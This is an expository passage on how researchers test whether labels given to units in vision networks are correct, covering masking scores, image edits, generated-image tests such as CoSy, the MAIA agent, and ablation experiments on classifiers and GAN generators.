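Masking makes exceptions out of ordinary photographs. La Rosa and colleagues ask whether a unit recognizes planes or only "planes into the sky", and their label masking score addresses this kind of question. For each image $x$, they hide everything except the pixels that carry the label, which gives a masked image $\theta(x)$. They then compare the unit's activation maps for the two versions, using only the positions $M(x)$ where the original activation was in the range that they want to explain:

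$$\text{Label masking} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \cos\big(M(x)\,A(\theta(x)),\; M(x)\,A(x)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the activation map, $n$ is the number of images with activations in the range, and cos is cosine similarity. A high score should mean that the labelled region alone is enough to produce the unit's activations.

For the last layer of a ResNet18, the scores were:

| Labels | Mean label masking score | Standard deviation |
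|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, one concept | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Up to three concepts, top 0.5% of activations | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Range 1 (weakest activations) | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Range 2 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Range 3 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Range 4 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Range 5 (strongest activations) | 0.58 | 0.23 |

These figures are a poor guide to which labels are right. The two weakest ranges have the highest scores, although many of their labels are the uninformative defaults. This is probably because a label such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" covers much of the picture, so masking hides relatively little. Scene labels, which make up most of the Network Dissection labels here, cover the whole picture. Masking then hides nothing, and the similarity is exactly 1 whatever the unit responds to.

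Another problem is that cosine similarity compares the pattern of the activations but not their strength. If hiding the background reduces a unit's activations at three positions from 4, 6 and 5 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the similarity is still 1, even though the response has fallen by 90%. A unit that needs both airplane and sky could therefore score well for "airplane". The ratio of the mean activations after and before masking would show the drop.

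The formula also seems to include images where the label is absent. As reported earlier, the average unit's strong activations touch its Network Dissection label in only 14% of the images. If the code follows the printed formula, that 14% can contribute at most 0.14 to the mean of 0.62. The rest must come from images where the activation lies entirely outside the label, and similarity after masking in those images is no evidence that the label is right.

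Masking can still be useful if one measures how strongly the unit activates and masks each concept separately. For an airplane unit, this means hiding the sky while leaving the airplane visible, then hiding the airplane while leaving the sky visible. This can rule out a co-occurring concept that occupies different pixels, but not one that shares the labeled concept's pixels, such as the black of a tyre.

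Masking a photograph makes it unlike the training images because it adds a sharp edge and a solid block of colour. A genuine airplane detector might respond weakly because the large grey area disrupts the rest of the network, while an edge detector might respond to the outline of the mask. Hiding a random region of the same size gives a baseline for these effects, and repeating the test with a blurred background instead of a blank one would show whether the fill matters.

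### Pasting and removing objects

Editing replaces a region with something plausible instead of leaving it blank. With one photograph of an airplane in the sky and one of a living room, an editor can fill all four groups by pasting the airplane into the living room and painting it out of the sky. The images with and without the airplane then share the same background, lighting and camera angle in each scene.

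Mu and Andreas used edits of this kind to test whether their compositional labels could predict a network's mistakes. They chose a scene class, found the units with the largest weights for it, and read the labels for something that didn't seem to belong. They then edited a photograph accordingly:

| Edit | What the label suggested | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Turn water blue | A unit for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole" | Swimming hole to grotto |
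| Paste an igloo into a corridor | A unit that supports "clean room" also fires on ice and igloos | Corridor to clean room |

The water edit also changed the prediction in several other networks trained on the same scenes, but the igloo edit did not work on all of them. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo edit was fairly reliable, while another edit, meant to turn "street" into "fire escape", was less reliable. If the pasted object was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class.

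These results show that the labels can be useful, but they are weaker evidence about the units because Mu and Andreas measured how the edits changed the network's prediction, not the unit's activation. AlexNet doesn't contain the ResNet's water unit, so a network without that unit can evidently react to the same edit. Turning water blue may change hundreds of units, any of which could have changed the prediction. Measuring the unit's activation before and after the edit would test its label directly. Ablating the unit would separately test whether it influences the prediction.

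Image edits can rule out a co-occurring concept as the cause of a unit's activation if the edit can remove it and leave the labeled concept intact. This works less well for properties that belong together, since an airplane without wings is arguably no longer an airplane. Edits can also introduce artifacts. Pasting can leave a visible border or an object at an impossible scale, and removal can leave a shadow. Pasting a different object of the same size in the same place serves as a control for pasting. If a sofa raises the activation as much as an airplane does, the unit is probably responding to the border or to any large object in that position.

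### Generated images: CoSy

Text-to-image models can supply as many images as a test needs, including scenes that nobody has photographed. To score a label, *CoSy* generates images from it, records the unit's mean activation on each one, and compares these activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. The standard version makes 50 images per label with Stable Diffusion XL, using the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept. For networks trained on scenes, the prompt is "photo of" followed by the concept.

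The main score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph does. If $A_1$ holds the activations on generated images and $A_0$ those on the controls,

$$AUC = \frac{\text{pairs with } a_0 < a_1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

A score of 1 means that every generated image activates the unit more than every control image does, and 0.5 is chance level. A second score, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the unit's average activation on the generated images and its average on the controls, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

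The framework passed a basic check on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen ones had between 0.44 and 0.49. Kopf and colleagues, who developed the framework, then scored labels for 50 hidden units in each of six networks. MILAN writes free-form descriptions of the regions that most activate a unit, and INVERT searches an annotated dataset for the concept with the highest AUC.

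| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage in this test because it chooses labels by the same kind of score. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture. Even so, the test clearly separates labels related to a unit from unrelated ones.

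The AUC on generated images doesn't separate a concept from its companion, because the controls are ordinary photographs. Suppose sky appears in 95% of the generated airplane images and 20% of the controls, and a sky detector fires equally strongly whenever there is sky. In 76% of pairs, the generated image has sky and the control doesn't, so the generated image scores higher. In another 23%, both have sky or neither does, and the generated image would score higher in about half of those through small random differences. The AUC for "airplane" is then 0.76 + 0.115, or about 0.88, which is as good as many of the scores in the table. Like balanced accuracy, AUC also ignores how rare a concept is, so it can be high even when there are many false alarms.

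Changing the control images would fix much of this. If every control image showed an empty sky, the same sky detector would have an AUC of 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, while a genuine airplane detector would still score close to 1. The unit that needs both an airplane and sky would also score close to 1, so finding it requires another set of images showing airplanes without sky. The framework's code could run both comparisons with only a change of images.

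Image generators, though, usually add sky to a picture of an airplane even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The close-up prompt reduces this problem a little by leaving less room for a background, but the "photo of" prompt doesn't. Generated images also tend to show typical examples, which may be why output units responded slightly more strongly to them than to real photographs of the same class. A label could therefore pass a test on 50 generated airliners and still fail on biplanes, seaplanes or wreckage.

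### MAIA, an agent that designs its own tests

The methods so far need a person to choose which co-occurring concept to test. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave this job to MAIA, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA writes short programs, runs them on a unit and uses the results to plan the next experiment. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that most activate the unit, generate new images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and edit existing ones with InstructPix2Pix. In one experiment, it tested whether a unit responded to bow ties by generating images of a pet and a child wearing them. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse.

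Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. Human experts used the same tools to describe a quarter of these units, and MILAN, which runs no experiments, served as a baseline. To compare the descriptions, a language model turned each one into seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. From the 42 prompts that the three descriptions produced for each unit, another language model picked the seven that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least. DALL-E 3 generated the images.

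In all three networks, images matching MAIA's descriptions activated the units more than images matching MILAN's, and often about as much as images matching the experts' descriptions. Pooling the prompts can reveal what a description omits. If a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one description mentions only trains, the images treated as unrelated to that description may include dogs from another description's prompts, which would activate the unit strongly. But this works only if another description mentions dogs. If all three descriptions of a sky detector were about airplanes, the 42 prompts might not include an empty sky.

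A second test used 85 synthetic units, built from an object detector and a segmentation model so that their true behaviour was known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. This last kind is the unit that needs both. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the better match:

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
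|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

These figures pool all three kinds of unit, so they don't show how often MAIA identified that a unit responds to dogs only when a leash is present. A judge might also prefer "dogs" to a worse description even if neither mentions the leash.

The experiment closest to the problem of co-occurring concepts used Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which each of four breeds usually appears against its own kind of background. The test images swap the backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on them does badly. MAIA examined the 50 most informative units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. Rott Shaham and colleagues then trained a new classifier on just those units, still using the images with the misleading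 backgrounds:

| Units used | Number of units | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All units (original network) | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| The 22 most informative | 22 | 75.7% |
| Random units from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4's descriptions of top images | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
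| The 22 most informative, using balanced data | 22 | 86.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the two GPT-4 rows. Without experiments, GPT-4's choices were about as good as random ones, probably because the top images for a confounded unit show both the dog and the background. With experiments, it chose units that were much more robust to background changes. The result comes from one small network and a dataset built around strong confounds, and the selected units were evaluated together, so a few may still respond to backgrounds. Still, it is good evidence that testing units on new images reveals confounds that are not apparent from their top images.

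MAIA's image tools also made errors that can lead to the wrong conclusion in the two-by-two comparison. InstructPix2Pix sometimes left an object in place, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion had trouble with negative instructions, such as a flagpole without a flag. If half of the images meant to show an airplane without sky do contain sky, the invented sky detector averages 5.5 on that group instead of 1, and looks like a unit that responds to either airplanes or sky. Rott Shaham and colleagues recommend positive instructions, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. "An airplane in a carpeted hall" should likewise work better than "an airplane without sky", but someone still has to check the images.

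Image tools have improved since these 2022 models, and MAIA did better with DALL-E 3. Better tools alone won't correct the agent's judgement, though. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA shows confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples, and they say people still need to supervise it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o, at a cost of about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 units and $116 for 100 ViT units. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the ViT units. At the ResNet price, describing all 2,048 units in the layer would cost about $1,300, which is affordable for a research group but far more than calculating an IoU costs.

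### Where to look for rival causes

A two-by-two comparison can rule out only the co-occurring concept it tests. The concepts with the second- and third-highest IoU are obvious first candidates, followed by anything that appears repeatedly in the unit's top images.

An image optimised to excite the unit can suggest causes that are missing from the vocabulary. A program starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel slightly would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. If the result for an "airplane" unit is a smooth blue gradient with no wing-like shape, sky is worth testing. If the result is full of long pale shapes, white boats and fluorescent tubes are worth testing.

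An optimised image can only suggest what a unit might detect. La Rosa and colleagues point out that these images are often abstract, capture few of the patterns a unit responds to and can differ from one run to the next. An image without sky is therefore not evidence that the unit ignores sky. People also have to interpret these images, which proved difficult for hidden units in Gale and colleagues' study.

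### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have kept MAIA's basic approach of proposing a description and then testing it on new images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's code and edits images to make "controlled counterfactuals", pairs that should differ in only one respect. Its agent can run several blocks of code in one experiment and reuse earlier results, which makes it easier to make a full set of comparisons on the same images.

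*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar procedure to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using digital twins (networks that imitate the responses of recorded neurons). It describes in words the images that most excite and most suppress each neuron, generates new images from those descriptions, and checks whether the twin responds as predicted. Suppressing images are also useful for testing units in artificial networks. If empty skies were among the images that most suppress an "airplane" unit, the unit could not be a simple sky detector.

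*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label the features of sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models, so these tests now extend beyond the single channels that Network Dissection labels. The agent's instructions call for one to three prompts or edits per experiment and end the investigation after 25 rounds. With one experiment per round, that is at most 75 prompts or edits. Splitting them evenly across four groups to test a single companion concept would leave fewer than 20 per group, and testing two or three companions would leave even fewer.

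The best current practice is to treat any label as a hypothesis, test it on new images that differ in one respect at a time, and measure the unit's activation. The Spawrious results support this kind of testing, but there is less evidence about how many images an agent needs or how often its final description is wrong. A planned set of comparisons is therefore safer than letting the agent stop when its confidence is high.

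### A protocol for checking a label

Before measuring anything, list the rival causes and decide how large a difference would count. Otherwise it's too easy to explain away a bad result. Then work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Sort existing photographs into the four groups for each rival. Reject the label if the rival alone activates the unit about as much as the concept and the rival together, or if the concept alone activates it no more than photographs with neither.
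2. Hide the concept in photographs that strongly activate the unit, and hide a random region of the same size for comparison. Reject the label if hiding the concept lowers the activation no more than hiding the random region does.
3. Replace the concept with another object of the same size, and separately replace the background. Reject the label if the unit stays active without the concept. If it goes quiet when only the background changes, reject the plain label in favour of one that includes the background, such as "airplane in the sky".
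4. Generate at least 50 images for each group, include unusual examples of the concept, and discard any image that doesn't match its prompt. Reject the label if the unit responds only to typical examples, or if the difference between the concept alone and the rival alone disappears.
5. Look for strong activations on images that contain neither the concept nor any of the rivals. If they are common, reject the label as a full description of the unit, add whatever those images share to the list of rivals, and return to the first step.

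## What does switching a unit off show about its label?

Setting a unit's activation to zero, known as ablation, shows what the network uses the unit for, not what makes it fire. If the network's output changes a lot, the unit matters to the network. Whether this change also supports the unit's label depends on whether the label describes the unit's input or its output.

### What drives a unit and what it is used for

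Most readers take a Network Dissection label to describe which inputs activate a unit, so they expect a "car" unit to fire on cars. Oikarinen and colleagues call this kind of label input-based, because it is meant to approximate the function from an image to the unit's activation. An output-based label would describe how the unit's activation affects the rest of the network, such as by making the answer "street" more likely.

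A label can correctly suggest how a unit affects the network's answer but be wrong about what activated the unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes an adversarial attack, a change to an image that is too small to see but alters the network's answer. The attack made Bau and colleagues' scene classifier call a ski resort a bedroom. It lowered the activations of units labelled with snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units labelled with beds, heads and sofas in places where the photograph showed none of these. The "bed" unit's activation counted towards the answer "bedroom", as its label would suggest, even though no bed had caused it.

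Researchers who label units in language models have begun to test labels separately against the inputs that activate a unit and the outputs it changes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores descriptions on both, and finds that combining input-based and output-based descriptions is more faithful than using either alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) finds that units with high input scores are typical of early layers, while those with high output scores appear in later ones. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in middle layers, the texts that activate a unit don't reliably indicate its effect on the output.

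### Removing units from a scene classifier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and measured the accuracy lost on each class:

| What the unit's top images show | Classes that lost the most accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beds | Youth hostel (23 points), bedroom (15 points) |
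| Waterfalls | Waterfall (50 points), fountain, hot spring |
| Trade signs on a white background | Ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |

Removing the bed unit lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by 0.06 points, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a single unit does. This largely reconciles the result with Morcos and colleagues' earlier finding that highly selective units are not especially important to overall accuracy. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) likewise concluded that interpretable units are not critical to a network's generalization, but that finding too leaves open how much the units matter to particular classes.

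*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extends the experiment to groups of units. Bau and colleagues used the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. For each scene class, they removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining the network, and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. They ranked the units on training images and tested the groups on held-out images, so chance errors in the test images couldn't make a unit look important.

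Accuracy on a single class here is balanced accuracy, with chance at 50%. For "ski resort", the results were:

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern holds across classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

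The last row of the table may overstate how well the 20 remaining units recognize ski resorts. A network that misclassifies 98% of all photographs might be labeling many of them as ski resorts. If it recognized 90% of ski resorts but also accepted 35% of other scenes, its balanced accuracy would still be 77.5%. The experiment nevertheless shows that a small group of units supplies most of the information the network uses to recognize a class.

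Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection done by these units is "not spurious". This is fair if it means that the network uses the units' activations. But the result doesn't show that the labels are right, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy, which they calculated without the labels.

The labels are used only afterwards, to interpret the results. The four most important units for "ski resort" have labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which fit a ski resort. Four random labels would probably not fit as well, which is some evidence that the labels are related to what the units do. But confounded labels would also fit. The "house" unit could be responding to steep roofs, and the "tree" unit to dark vertical shapes against snow.

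### Why a confounded label can pass

Suppose removing a "car" unit makes a network worse at recognizing streets. This would happen if the unit detected cars, but also if it detected wheels or road texture.

In a linear classifier like the one that recognized the "gardening" photograph, removing unit $n$ lowers the score for "street" by its weight times its activation:

$$\Delta s = w_n x_n$$

If the unit has an activation of 5 on a street photograph and a weight of 0.4, switching it off lowers the score by 2. The drop is the same whether a car, a wheel or the road surface produced the activation. The VGG-16 has more layers between the unit and the answer, which makes the effect harder to calculate, but those layers also receive only the activation, not what caused it.

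The full list of classes that lose accuracy when a unit is switched off is more informative than any one of them. Losses on "ambulance" and "tow truck" alone would suggest a vehicle detector, but an added loss on "pop bottle" makes lettering or a logo on a pale background more likely. Similarly, a road-texture unit might matter for recognizing empty highways, and a wheel unit for recognizing bicycle shops.

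The list can still mislead, because it also reflects what other evidence the network has for each class. Removing the bed unit hurt recognition of "youth hostel" more than "bedroom". Perhaps the unit responds most strongly to bunk beds, or the network can recognize a bedroom from its curtains and lamps but has little else to identify a hostel by.

Ablation is no substitute for the previous section's image tests in finding out what drives a unit, even if we split the street photographs into those with cars and those without. Removing a unit that is already at zero on empty streets changes nothing there, whereas removing a road-texture unit should change the score. But the activations show this difference directly and more reliably, because a unit can be highly active and still have no effect on the score if later layers give it little weight.

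### Adding and removing objects in generated images

Ablation tests a label more directly in a network that produces images. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Its units act before the picture exists, so the label "tree" means that a unit is active where a tree will appear, not that it detects one. This suggests that the unit helps to draw the tree.

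Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, point out that a unit can correlate with an object without causing it. They therefore switched groups of units on and off and compared the pictures. If $x_i$ is the picture with the group $U$ switched on, $x_a$ the picture with it switched off, and $s_c$ marks the pixels that show concept $c$, the average causal effect is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

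The average covers many pictures and positions. The method can also search for the group of units with the largest effect. Switching off groups found this way removed more trees than switching off the groups with the highest IoU for "tree", so a unit that overlaps closely with trees doesn't necessarily have a large effect on drawing them.

The 2020 paper chose units by IoU alone, so it is the better test of the labels. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched "tree". Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

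*GAN Dissection* then forced the 20 units that best matched "door" to high activations at one position at a time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. They almost never appeared in trees or in the sky. The same change to the door units had a larger effect on later layers when it was made on a building than near trees or sky, so later layers seem to suppress a door in an implausible place.

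In these experiments, the label predicts which object will change when the units are removed, and anyone can check this by looking at the picture. If the "tree" units had really been units for sky, which often appears next to trees, removing them should have altered the sky. A change in the predicted object is much stronger evidence for a label than a fall in accuracy on "ski resort", but it only shows what the units produce and doesn't carry over to labels in classifiers.

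### What the changed picture leaves open

The result for trees comes from switching off 20 units together. The total could be the same if ten of them drew trees and the other ten had little effect, yet all 20 would be labeled "tree". Switching off each unit separately would help to tell them apart, though a unit might appear to do nothing only because others compensate for it. Even with all 20 off, 46.7% of tree pixels remain, so other units also help to draw trees.

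The change could also occur if the units draw foliage rather than whole trees. Switching them off would still remove most of a tree's pixels, but the label "tree" would be too broad. Checking hedges and bare winter trees would help to separate the two explanations. If the units draw foliage, switching them off should shrink hedges and leave bare branches in place.

The door experiment has a similar gap. Doors appear only on buildings, so it's impossible to test whether the units would produce a door without a building. The units might encode an opening in a wall, which the generator then turns into a door where a door makes sense. Their ability to produce doors on top of existing windows would be consistent with encoding either doors or openings.

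Bau and colleagues found that removing "window" units made windows smaller in some scenes or replaced them with similar objects, such as paintings. Something else in the network apparently still produced a framed rectangle on the wall, and the removed units may have supplied only what makes it look like a window.

Some objects are also harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Failing to remove an object is therefore weak evidence against a unit's label, since the network may have several ways of drawing an object it nearly always includes.

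Another problem with the measurement is that the same segmentation model supplied the labels and counted the changed pixels, and its mean IoU on objects was only 23.4%. If it misclassified bushes as trees, units that generate bushes could get the label "tree", and the test would seem to confirm that label when the bushes disappeared. Having people inspect a sample of the pictures, or counting the pixels with a different model, would guard against this.

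Ablation could also help when a unit has two conflicting labels. In one living-room generator, people who saw a unit's top 20 images labeled it "sofa", while the automatic method, using 1,000 images, labeled it "ceiling". A quick test would be to switch the unit off and see whether sofas or ceilings change in the generated images. If both changed, each label would be a partial fit.

### Do these experiments answer the critics?

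Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Overlap scores address only the first condition. He finds the 2018 ablation experiments unconvincing because removing a unit lowers accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. From this he infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units from a ResNet would probably do little harm to its ability to detect airplanes.

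He is right about the gap in the overlap scores, but the inference about the 37 units is doubtful. Even if removing any single unit does little damage, removing them all can do a lot, because small losses add up and because units may compensate for one another when only one is missing. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that did the most damage to a class. The class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while random removals had almost no effect. But those units were chosen for the damage they did, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a group chosen by its label were removed. A direct test would remove all 37 airplane units and compare the effect with that of removing 37 other units that are equally active.

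Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with all 1,198 concepts, which scene class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. On units from two networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Overlap scores evidently contain information about a unit's role. But a wheel unit overlaps with wheels, cars and streets, and the classifier can predict that units with this pattern matter for street scenes without identifying which of the three drives the unit.

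The experiments on generators come much closer to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, and he calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction. They still don't meet his requirement that removing the units should destroy the concept's role, since almost half of the tree pixels remained.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* raises a different objection to the classifier experiments. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units tends to hurt the corresponding classes most, but they think this fits their view that the units respond to features only weakly correlated with those classes. To help the network recognize a class, a feature only has to be more common in that class than in the classes the network might confuse with it. If a texture appeared in 90% of bedrooms and 30% of other rooms, the network could use it to recognize bedrooms,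 and removing its unit would hurt accuracy on "bedroom" even though the unit also fired in many rooms without a bed.

"Weakly" seems to understate the most extreme case. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, the unit probably responds to something that most waterfalls have and similar scenes often lack. That feature could be white vertical streaks rather than waterfalls, so the objection to calling the unit a waterfall detector still applies.
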